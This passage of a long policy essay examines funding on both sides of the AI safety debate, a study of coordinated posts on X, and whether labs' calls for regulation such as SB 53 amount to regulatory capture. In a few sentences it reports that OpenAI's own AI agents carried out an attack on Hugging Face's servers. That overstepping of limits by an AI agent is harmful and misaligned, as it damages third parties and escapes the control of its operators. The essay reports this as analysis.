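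Some recipients don't fit easily with the idea that a fund is buying one message. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, received $777,000 in 2025. Palladium, the magazine that published Ben Landau-Taylor's attack on the doomers' strategy, received $100,000 in 2024.

### The critics' other donors

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen calls it the most influential institution around effective altruism because "it has the money". Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's Series A, so he and Tallinn, the two best-known donors to AI safety, were both early backers of a frontier lab. In 2026 he joined Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which grew to an expected $63.64 million. The round included $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI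 Global. The fund now gives large-scale support to advocates of halting AI development as well as to reform advocates such as Encode.

The Future of Life Institute, which Musk has funded in the past, also makes grants, and not all of them are about extinction. Its *2025 Grants* includes one to "Unmasking AI", an initiative that examines the ties between big technology companies and governments.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay for some of this work. They and Tallinn contributed to a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI's contribution to the same fund is a reason to doubt that a payment from Tallinn signals hostility to the company.

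The accusers have stronger evidence about Humans First, a group that organised protests against data centres in July 2026 and calls itself a conservative social movement. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, cites a Fox News Digital review of incorporation records that list staff of the Center for AI Safety as the group's first employees. It also cites an NBC News report that the center lent Humans First its start-up money, but gives no sum. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff who now runs a pro-industry group, called Humans First a "front-group".

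Budowich's charge that the group is a front has some merit. A front group presents itself as independent while acting for a hidden sponsor, and a conservative who came to a protest because of the group's website would probably have wanted to know that a San Francisco AI safety nonprofit had helped to set it up. But a loan and some early staff don't show that the nonprofit still controls the group, and the group's public face, Amy Kremer, was a right-wing activist in her own right. Townhall puts more weight on the Green Party members who organised some of the protests, but their presence may only mean that people on the left dislike data centres too. Budowich offers no evidence for his further claim that the campaign serves "America's adversaries".

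Some versions of the network claim go well beyond what their sources support. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026) attributed Sanders's bill to ControlAI, a British campaign group whose only publicly named funder is Tallinn. Ji later corrected the article because ControlAI had written a British bill and only consulted on the American one.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) raises the more serious problem that investors in the labs also fund the organisations that assess them. One example is METR, which tests the capabilities and safety of AI models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes $775,000 from Tallinn for METR and a matching pledge of $1,426,000. If governments or labs come to rely on METR as a referee, Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is a conflict of interest that somebody should manage, even if METR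 has never softened a finding.

### The accusers' money

On the other side, the largest known donors work in the industry. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is spending on at least 48 congressional races. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, an OpenAI investor, gave $50 million in total. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. The New York Times reported in September that they had backed out of a pledge of another $25 million.

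Build American AI, the sister nonprofit of Leading the Future, has paid for messages more directly than anyone else in this dispute. According to Obsolete's account of reporting by Taylor Lorenz, whom the campaign tried to recruit, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project found that Build American AI was also paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the contract.

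Lorenz and Johnston also linked Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's house. If the link is real, somebody on the industry's side was helping to produce the kind of violent talk that people close to the super PAC blamed on AI's critics.

Innovation Council Action, Budowich's group, was supposed to be bigger. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that it planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections, with Sacks's blessing. Nearly three months after the launch, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* searched federal and state records and found no spending. One of the group's officers had filed to dissolve it and withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. A spokesperson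 said earlier reports of its spending remained accurate. The group may have been saving its money for the autumn, but the $100 million is only what it said it would spend.

Sacks endorsed a group that doesn't name its donors. He can't consistently treat a publicly listed grant as more suspicious than that group's undisclosed funding, though he may think political groups should keep the right not to name their donors.

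### Anthropic's political spending

Anthropic, which is on neither list of donors so far, has spent more on politics than Tallinn gave in his whole 2025 round. It has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes a federal law that would override state laws. It has also set up a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which accepts voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee.

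Public First Action wants AI companies to be more transparent, and it could reasonably be more transparent about its own donors. When Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* was published, Anthropic had given the group $20 million, specifying that the money could not go towards influencing federal elections. The article concluded that the at least $5.5 million Public First Action had passed to super PACs must have come from other donors, whom the group wouldn't name. The donors who gave directly to its super PACs are public, and include Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic.

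| Organisation | Main known donors | Amounts | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $34.33 million recommended in 2025; $63.64 million expected in 2026 | Recipients, sums and most of the recommenders |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | At least $40 million from Anthropic | Anthropic's gifts, but not its other donors |
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans; Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | $75 million from these donors | Donors and sums, in federal election records |
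| Innovation Council Action | Unknown | More than $100 million planned; no spending found by June 2026 | No donors |
| Humans First | Center for AI Safety (a loan) | Sum not reported | The press reported the loan |

These totals cover different kinds of spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money goes to technical research, biosecurity and journalism as well as lobbying, while Leading the Future exists to win elections. By June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million on elections and Public First more than $13 million. The safety side may well have spent more over the whole period because of Coefficient Giving's long record of grants, at least if one leaves out what the labs spend promoting their own products.

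Neither side consistently discloses more about its funding than the other. The critics' best-known fund is more open than Innovation Council Action, but Leading the Future is more open than Public First Action. Transformer also reported that some child-safety groups left a coalition called Parents & Kids Safe AI once they realized that OpenAI was paying for it.

### The Model Republic study

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) asked whether the attacks on AI safety groups after Coxon's resignation were ordinary scepticism or a coordinated industry campaign.

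With help from AI tools, he ran keyword searches on X, collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Posts along each line had been appearing for a while, and their number jumped right after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action or All-In. But people with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily, as did some on the left who think the safety warnings are hype. He concludes that the charge of running a concerted messaging campaign applies to the accusers as much as to their targets.

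His data support a modest version of that claim, that people with money in AI or jobs in the administration were prominent among the critics of AI safety that month. The study's evidence of coordination is much weaker. Keyword searches find only posts that use the chosen words, and any mistakes by the AI tools affect the counts. Because he chose accounts that were already pushing the narrative, he can't say what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. The jump in September doesn't prove much, since almost everyone who posts about AI was posting about Coxon that week. Showing that some accounts have overlapping ties is the same kind of evidence that Sacks offered about Encode and AI Futures, so both should be judged by the same standard.

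Johnston also has a stake in the answer. OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before, and The Midas Project, which he runs, received $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the work, preferably by running the same searches on pro-safety accounts and having people label the posts without knowing who wrote them. The influencer contracts are better evidence against the industry than the tweet counts, because they show payment for a particular message.

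### From money to falsehood

Suppose that every payment above is as bad as the accusers think. How much less should anyone then believe in the danger?

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and are not estimates. AI is dangerous in 20 of 100 possible situations, so a listener starts out 20% sure of the danger. A speaker with no stake in the matter warns in 18 of the 20 dangerous situations and, by mistake, in 24 of the 80 safe ones. A second speaker, whose funder likes warnings, also warns in 18 of the dangerous situations, but in 64 of the safe ones.

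| Speaker | Warnings when the danger is real | Warnings when it isn't | Belief in the danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 18 ÷ 42 = 43% |
| Funder likes warnings | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 ÷ 82 = 22% |

The first speaker is three times as likely to give the warning if the danger is real (90% against 30%), so hearing it more than doubles the listener's belief. The second speaker is only 1.125 times as likely to give it (90% against 80%), so the listener's belief barely changes. The legitimate point behind "follow the money" is that we learn little from a warning the speaker would have given anyway.

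Even then, belief in the danger ends up at 22%, slightly above where it began. If funding led a speaker to warn in every case, belief would stay at 20%. A warning could push it lower only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and taking a donor's money doesn't make anyone do that. Learning who funds a speaker can therefore justify disregarding his warning, but not treating it as evidence that there is no danger.

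Shared funding matters more when people treat the number of critics as evidence. Warnings from three independent speakers of the first type would raise the listener's belief from 20% to 87%, but if all three were repeating one source, their warnings would count as one and raise it only to 43%. Sacks has a good point here, because three reposts from a close-knit community are not three separate confirmations that Coxon is right.

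The discount also applies to reassurance from people with a stake in the industry, such as Huang and Andreessen. If someone with such a stake would call the fears overblown whether or not they were, his reassurance should lower a 20% belief that the fears are justified to perhaps 18%, using the same invented figures. A disinterested person's reassurance would lower it to 8%.

Listeners don't need to discount an argument for its funding if they can check it themselves. If Yudkowsky claims that a capable system will resist correction, a reader can look for a weak step, and who paid for the book doesn't change how strong the argument is. The same is true of the Hugging Face attack. The Stanford Review correctly notes that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, have many ties to effective altruism, but OpenAI had already admitted that its own agents carried it out. Funders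 can still affect which arguments people hear. Most people also don't have time to check everything, so in practice they rely on trust in the speaker, and then the discount applies again.

Coxon wrote in his thread that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, and within hours some of them confirmed under their own names that they do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". So Coxon seems to have described his colleagues' beliefs correctly, though his thread couldn't establish whether those beliefs are correct.

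### Choosing people who agree

Funding often affects only which speakers have a salary, whereas the calculation assumed that it changes what they say. Goertzel, an AI researcher, makes a version of the network claim in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). His main finding, which he presents as an exposé, is that Coxon was worried about AI long before he joined a lab. But this also means that Coxon's opinion came before the job and the publicity, and Goertzel himself calls the belief heartfelt. Encode is a similar case, since Sneha Revanur founded it before the fund's 2024 grant.

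When a funder picks people who already agree with it, they are still sincere, and their opinions deserve as much weight as before. But the funding distorts how common their view appears. If ten researchers in a hundred expect a catastrophe and a rich donor employs all ten as advocates, an audience that hears only advocates will think the whole field agrees. Investigating the ten advocates' finances would not correct that impression, but surveying all hundred researchers would.

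Leading the Future also mostly selects people who already agree with it. Andy Barr, whom it backs for the Senate in Kentucky, told a newspaper in March that he supports federal legislation to block state AI laws, and there is no reason to think he was lying. By contrast, an agency that offers influencers $5,000 for a video on an assigned theme is paying for words they might never have said otherwise.

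In practice, selecting which groups to fund can become closer to buying their views. The staff of a three-person organisation with one large donor know they might lose their funding if they change their minds, even if no one threatens them. The remedy is to have more donors who disagree with each other, which was one purpose of the matching pledges.

In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of the frontier labs to become very rich when their companies go public, and many of them to spend some of that money on AI safety. He warns that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive it, and that money which flows "too narrowly and visibly" will raise suspicion and strengthen opponents. The donors would owe their fortunes to the companies they want to restrain, and a future accuser like David Sacks could point that out without tracing a grant through Tallinn.

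## The claim that fear is a route to regulatory capture

Donations can't explain why Amodei, who runs one of the most valuable AI companies in the world, keeps asking governments to restrict AI companies. His accusers say that big labs frighten legislators into writing strict rules, knowing that a big lab can afford to follow them and a small one can't. This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Unlike "doomer" or "cult", the charge rests on a theory that economists developed decades before anyone applied it to AI.

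### Oil refiners, bootleggers and Baptists

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually gets regulation because it wants it, and that regulators then run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He asked why oil companies hadn't lobbied for cash instead of American import quotas, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He answered that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may join it.

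He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since 1938. In the early 1930s, he added, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the railway.

Stigler thought industries get only some of what they want from regulation. Government procedures are slow and expensive, outsiders gain a say in the industry's affairs, and small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. So a law that goes easy on small firms doesn't contradict his theory, at least in industries with many firms. The AI industry has a great many startups, though few frontier labs.

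Stigler never used the words "regulatory capture" in his article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A ProMarket retrospective admires the article but puts overclaiming first among its five weaknesses.

The part of this argument that people now apply to AI comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed regulations for the government. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of them. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws openly, and bootleggers support them because they remove the competition for that day. Yandle thought such alliances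 work best when the law addresses a real public concern. Andreessen borrowed the idea for his 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and lab chiefs as the bootleggers.

Yandle's theory helps to explain why a rule exists, but not whether it does any good. The bootleggers' profits don't show that alcohol is harmless. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of Stigler's view, held by the economist Sam Peltzman. He thinks that rules which do good on balance can still burden small firms more than large ones. Drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that new medicines are safe, which large firms can do much more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. On Peltzman's view, an AI safety law could both reduce the danger and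 protect Anthropic from competition.

### What SB 53's thresholds do to the argument

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork. This figure and the companies below are invented. The last column shows what happens if the law exempts firms with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Share if the law exempts smaller firms |
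|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm would pay 2,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. This is the strongest form of the capture argument, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. The exemption removes most of the problem, because the hardest-hit firm that still has to comply pays 0.4% of its revenue, which is unlikely to ruin it.

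California's transparency law, SB 53, has an exemption of this kind. The state senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also has annual gross revenue above $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties, and each must write, follow and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The text at ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable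 and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

A startup with $10 million in revenue that builds an app on another company's model is not a frontier developer under the law. A small company that trained a frontier model would have to meet some of the law's requirements, but the computing alone would cost so much that the paperwork would hardly be the main obstacle.

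SB 53 also doesn't require a lab to get permission to train or release a model, and the need for permission is what made Stigler's airline example so bad. An earlier draft went further than the final law and would have required outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An audit requirement would still have been much weaker than a licensing requirement.

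The thresholds don't fully protect small companies. A later legislature could lower them or add duties. Large labs could pass their costs on to the startups that buy access to their models, though $2 million spread over billions in sales would barely raise prices. Some rules also hurt small competitors by forbidding what they do rather than by raising their costs.

### From LeCun to Sacks

The claim was originally about open-source AI. In October 2023 LeCun, who was still at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying heavily and attempting regulatory capture. He feared that talk of extinction would lead governments to restrict open AI research and leave a few companies in control. Meta was giving away the weights of its models (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), so a rule against releasing weights would have hurt his employer. Around the same time Andrew Ng, a researcher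 who helped launch Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

LeCun and Ng's accusation had some basis. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That is close to the power Stigler described, and it would be particularly hard on developers of open models, since nobody can recall published weights if the agency withdraws the licence. But the accusation doesn't fit everyone who signed the extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton told Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to help Google shut out its competitors.

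David Sacks made the accusation as a government official. He had already said on the All-In podcast in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but that Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan piece that admires him, quotes him as suspecting "an agenda".

That October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on his fears about AI. He wrote that the technology was more like something grown than made, and that the companies growing it did not fully understand it. On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible"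 for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

The claim about startups is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Sacks apparently had in mind. His claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is also doubtful. Anthropic did support the bill, but Encode helped write it. DLA Piper also found many AI bills pending across the country that autumn, so state legislators were evidently interested in AI without Anthropic's prompting.

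Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports him saying that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and would have preferred a single federal standard, but backed SB 53 because Washington was moving slowly. He thought simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could help the whole industry. He compared transparency to the labels on food and medicine, and said he wanted to avoid a restrictive reaction like the one against nuclear power. That last argument is openly self-interested, though not in the way Sacks alleged, since a company that fears a harsh law later has a reason to support a mild one now.

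A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a statement about "inaccurate claims" regarding Anthropic's positions, and made a point of agreeing with Vice President JD Vance that AI's helpful uses should grow and its harmful ones shrink. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the row that followed. Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks answered by attacking Hoffman's political donations, which had no bearing on SB 53. Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's colleague at the White House, made a somewhat different charge, that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in one state to set the law for the whole country. California's laws often do have that effect, and one can object to it without believing that anyone is faking their fear of AI.

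Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, did not believe the claim. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he wrote that, after years of weighing corporate claims, he thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. That is one journalist's impression, though he had no obvious reason to flatter them. But sincerity matters less than both sides seemed to assume. In Yandle's story the Baptist and the bootlegger are different people, but a lab executive can be both. Amodei may be deeply worried about AI and also run the company that would gain most from the rules he proposes. Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks this makes the company worse, because its example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

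### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei later asked for more than SB 53, which was a modest law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted independent testers to check models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, and compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

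In August Sacks described a proposed testing body, which he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis were both behind, as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the queues at American driver-licensing offices. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval, that China would win, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". The complaints about China and capture are in tension, because a queue that slowed the leading American labs as much as Sacks feared would harm the companies that capture is supposed to protect. Both complaints could be right only if the rule hurt the leaders' smaller rivals even more.

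On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he said that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, “doomerism”, or regulatory capture".

Dario Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic would do this whatever the others did. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that the American government might have to issue waivers so that the labs could coordinate without breaking antitrust law. The Indian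 Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should meanwhile agree on voluntary standards, since laws take time.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express's *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Lab employees made their own appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Employees who hold shares in their companies would also profit from a protected market, so the letter doesn't settle the question of motive.

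In a Bloomberg interview reported by Asianet Newsable, Ng called the fear of extinction more science fiction than science and said that "this wave of PR" had started again, probably for similar purposes. He wanted the industry to work on practical problems such as testing and cybersecurity. Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, went further on CNBC, saying that AI companies had realized they had no moats to keep competitors away and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

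Eisman suggested a motive but gave no evidence that anyone had acted on it. The incident Amodei cited was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and a company seeking a favourable law would be unlikely to manufacture a crisis by breaking into someone else's servers.

Other critics looked at what the proposals would do. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new firms can. It also points out that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive. That is a fair reason to be careful with his next warning, but OpenAI was holding back its own product, which is poor evidence of a plan to restrict competitors.

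The most detailed version is The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which concedes that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions. It argues that the burdens of regulation would strangle new companies, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, the figure is more worrying than any invented compliance cost. $200 million a year is 1% of $20 billion in revenue but 40% of $500 million. Anthropic chose to spend that much, and a law might require far less. But if regulators came to treat Anthropic's arrangement as the standard, a revenue threshold of $500 million would be much too low to protect the next competitor.

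The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei hopes to pre-empt government rules, not bring them about, by setting up a standards body that the companies run themselves. It raises similar doubts about Hassabis, who favours a public-private body and had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August to work on AGI and governance. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks that whatever the executives believe, their warnings draw attention away from data centres and military AI just as opposition to those is growing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's Global Times saw an American attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

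Eisman and The Tribune can't both be right about the labs' aims, since one says the labs want government rules and the other says they want to avoid them. But both raise a sensible concern about who will write the rules. That concern applies to Amodei's proposal to let competitors agree on how fast to go, whatever his motives, because antitrust law exists to prevent the largest producers from agreeing to limit what they make.

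### Whether a halt would help the leaders

People who allege regulatory capture often accuse everyone who warns about AI. The charge fits a leading lab that asks for rules it can afford to follow. Reform advocates such as Encode have no AI product to protect, so they can at most be what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Baptists", people who support a regulation on moral grounds while others profit from it.

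The theory has more trouble explaining advocates of a halt. PauseAI wants the labs to stop, and the leading labs have the most to lose from stopping, since investors value them for models they haven't built yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". No leading company supports the campaign, so it lacks a bootlegger, meaning a business that would profit from the rule.

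The best reply is that a slowdown could freeze the leaders' advantage. The strength of that reply depends on the kind of slowdown, as an example with invented numbers can show. The leading lab's best model scores 100 on an ability scale, and the follower's best model scores 70. Each lab gains 10 points a month, so the follower is three months behind. Here is where they would stand after a year under different rules.

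| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 220 | 190 | 30 |
| Nobody may train new models | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A ban on training preserves the lead and protects the leader from being overtaken, which could easily happen in a real race. The leader would also save whatever it had planned to spend on the next model. That might appeal to a company that was losing money or expected to fall behind. But the leader gives up 120 points of progress that it could have sold. A ceiling on ability is worse for the leader, because the follower catches up within three months. Under either rule, a competitor in a country that ignored it would reach 190 and be far ahead of both companies. This is one reason Amodei wants China to be part of any agreement and American chips kept out of Chinese hands in the meantime.

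Companies that are behind have more to gain from a pause than the leaders do. Musk signed a public call for one in 2023, the same year he started xAI. He had been warning about AI for years, so the timing doesn't prove he was insincere. But under the capture theory, a challenger who asks everyone to stop deserves more suspicion than a leader who does.

Amodei's plan lies between these rules. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. The rule would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A company further behind could keep going at full speed and narrow the gap, but would also have to wait once it got near the frontier.

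### What the labs asked for and what it cost them

The leading labs have mostly not welcomed safety laws, though one would expect them to if these laws were their route to a protected market. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI had asked the governor to accept other forms of compliance, and said after SB 53 passed that it could "live with it".

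An accuser can still argue that regulation helps Anthropic against other large AI companies, because a law requiring what Anthropic already does would add compliance costs only for its rivals. One X user, quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), suggested that the real title of Amodei's essay was "We Must Regulate My Competition". The argument is weak for SB 53, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety frameworks before the law required them. It may be stronger for the later proposals, since Anthropic adopted some of the measures before asking Congress to impose them.

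Amodei's essays of June, September and November contain enough detail to compare with what a company bent on capture would want.

| What such a company would want | What Amodei or Clark has asked for | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that fall on small firms too | Thresholds that spare startups | No |
| A federal law that overrides stricter states | A federal minimum, with room for states to go further in many areas | No |
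| Protection from lawsuits for firms that follow the rules | Companies stay liable for careless harm even if they comply | No |
| Official power to stop rivals' models | Power to block the training, use or release of dangerous frontier models | Yes |
| Permission to coordinate with rivals | Government support, possibly including antitrust waivers | Yes |
| Rules that open-weight developers can't meet | Strong security to protect the weights of advanced models | Yes, unless the law makes an exception |

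The first three rows are strong evidence against the accusation. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, wants the federal override that Amodei has declined to ask for, and a company that cared only about its own costs would want one too. The last row is the accusers' best point, and it is close to what LeCun and Ng said in 2023. A rule requiring developers to guard their weights would end open release above the threshold, because published weights can't be guarded, and an exemption based on revenue wouldn't help a large open-weight company such as Meta. The rule has a safety justification, since nobody can withdraw published weights that turn out to be dangerous, but it would also remove some of Anthropic's competition.

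Amodei does recognize part of the problem. He wrote in June that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a power to block models needs protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, thinks that isn't enough. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, and that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. He is probably right about the danger. In Stigler's airline example, a board's discretion over newcomers was enough to protect the existing airlines for thirty years, without a biased law.

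Support for regulation has also hurt Anthropic politically, though it is hard to say how much. Sacks attacked the company repeatedly, and Bloomberg reported that his criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of it. Sacks denied this and noted that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. The company had also quarrelled with the administration over other things. It opposed a plan to block state AI laws for ten years, and Amodei had criticized the policy on chip exports to China and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Its support for regulation may soon do it less harm. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress weeks after Amodei published Part 2.

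Anthropic's commercial sacrifices are easier to measure. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. He called the delay "very substantial", since the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over a competitor. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

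A company that only wanted to burden its rivals could have waited for the law. But outsiders have only Amodei's word that the training would otherwise have begun in November, and smaller research projects inside Anthropic continued. The company has also gone public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air, and may benefit more from a reputation for caution than from the six weeks. Having slowed down, Anthropic now has a stronger reason to want a law that slows everyone else, but an honest company would want that law too, because less careful labs would otherwise overtake it.

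## Whether the public was persuaded

Sacks spoke on a podcast, Huang gave interviews and Andreessen published an essay, so all three were addressing the wider public as well as their critics. By October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. So the attacks on AI's critics didn't win the public over, though they may have left people less worried than they would otherwise have been, or persuaded only part of the public.

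### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from an experiment. Researchers would show all participants the same warning about AI, tell a randomly chosen half that the speaker is a doomer or that a certain donor pays him, and then ask everyone how much they believe the warning. Because chance decides who hears the accusation, it would almost certainly be the cause of any large difference between the two halves.

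Polls can help too, but only if opinion moves soon after a burst of accusations, moves most among the people who heard them, and nothing else important happens in the meantime. The last condition rarely holds, because the accusers speak up when a warning is getting attention. Johnston found that attacks on AI safety groups jumped right after Coxon's resignation, when millions of people were reading the warning. A rise in worry that week wouldn't show that the attacks had backfired, and it could easily hide a modest persuasive effect.

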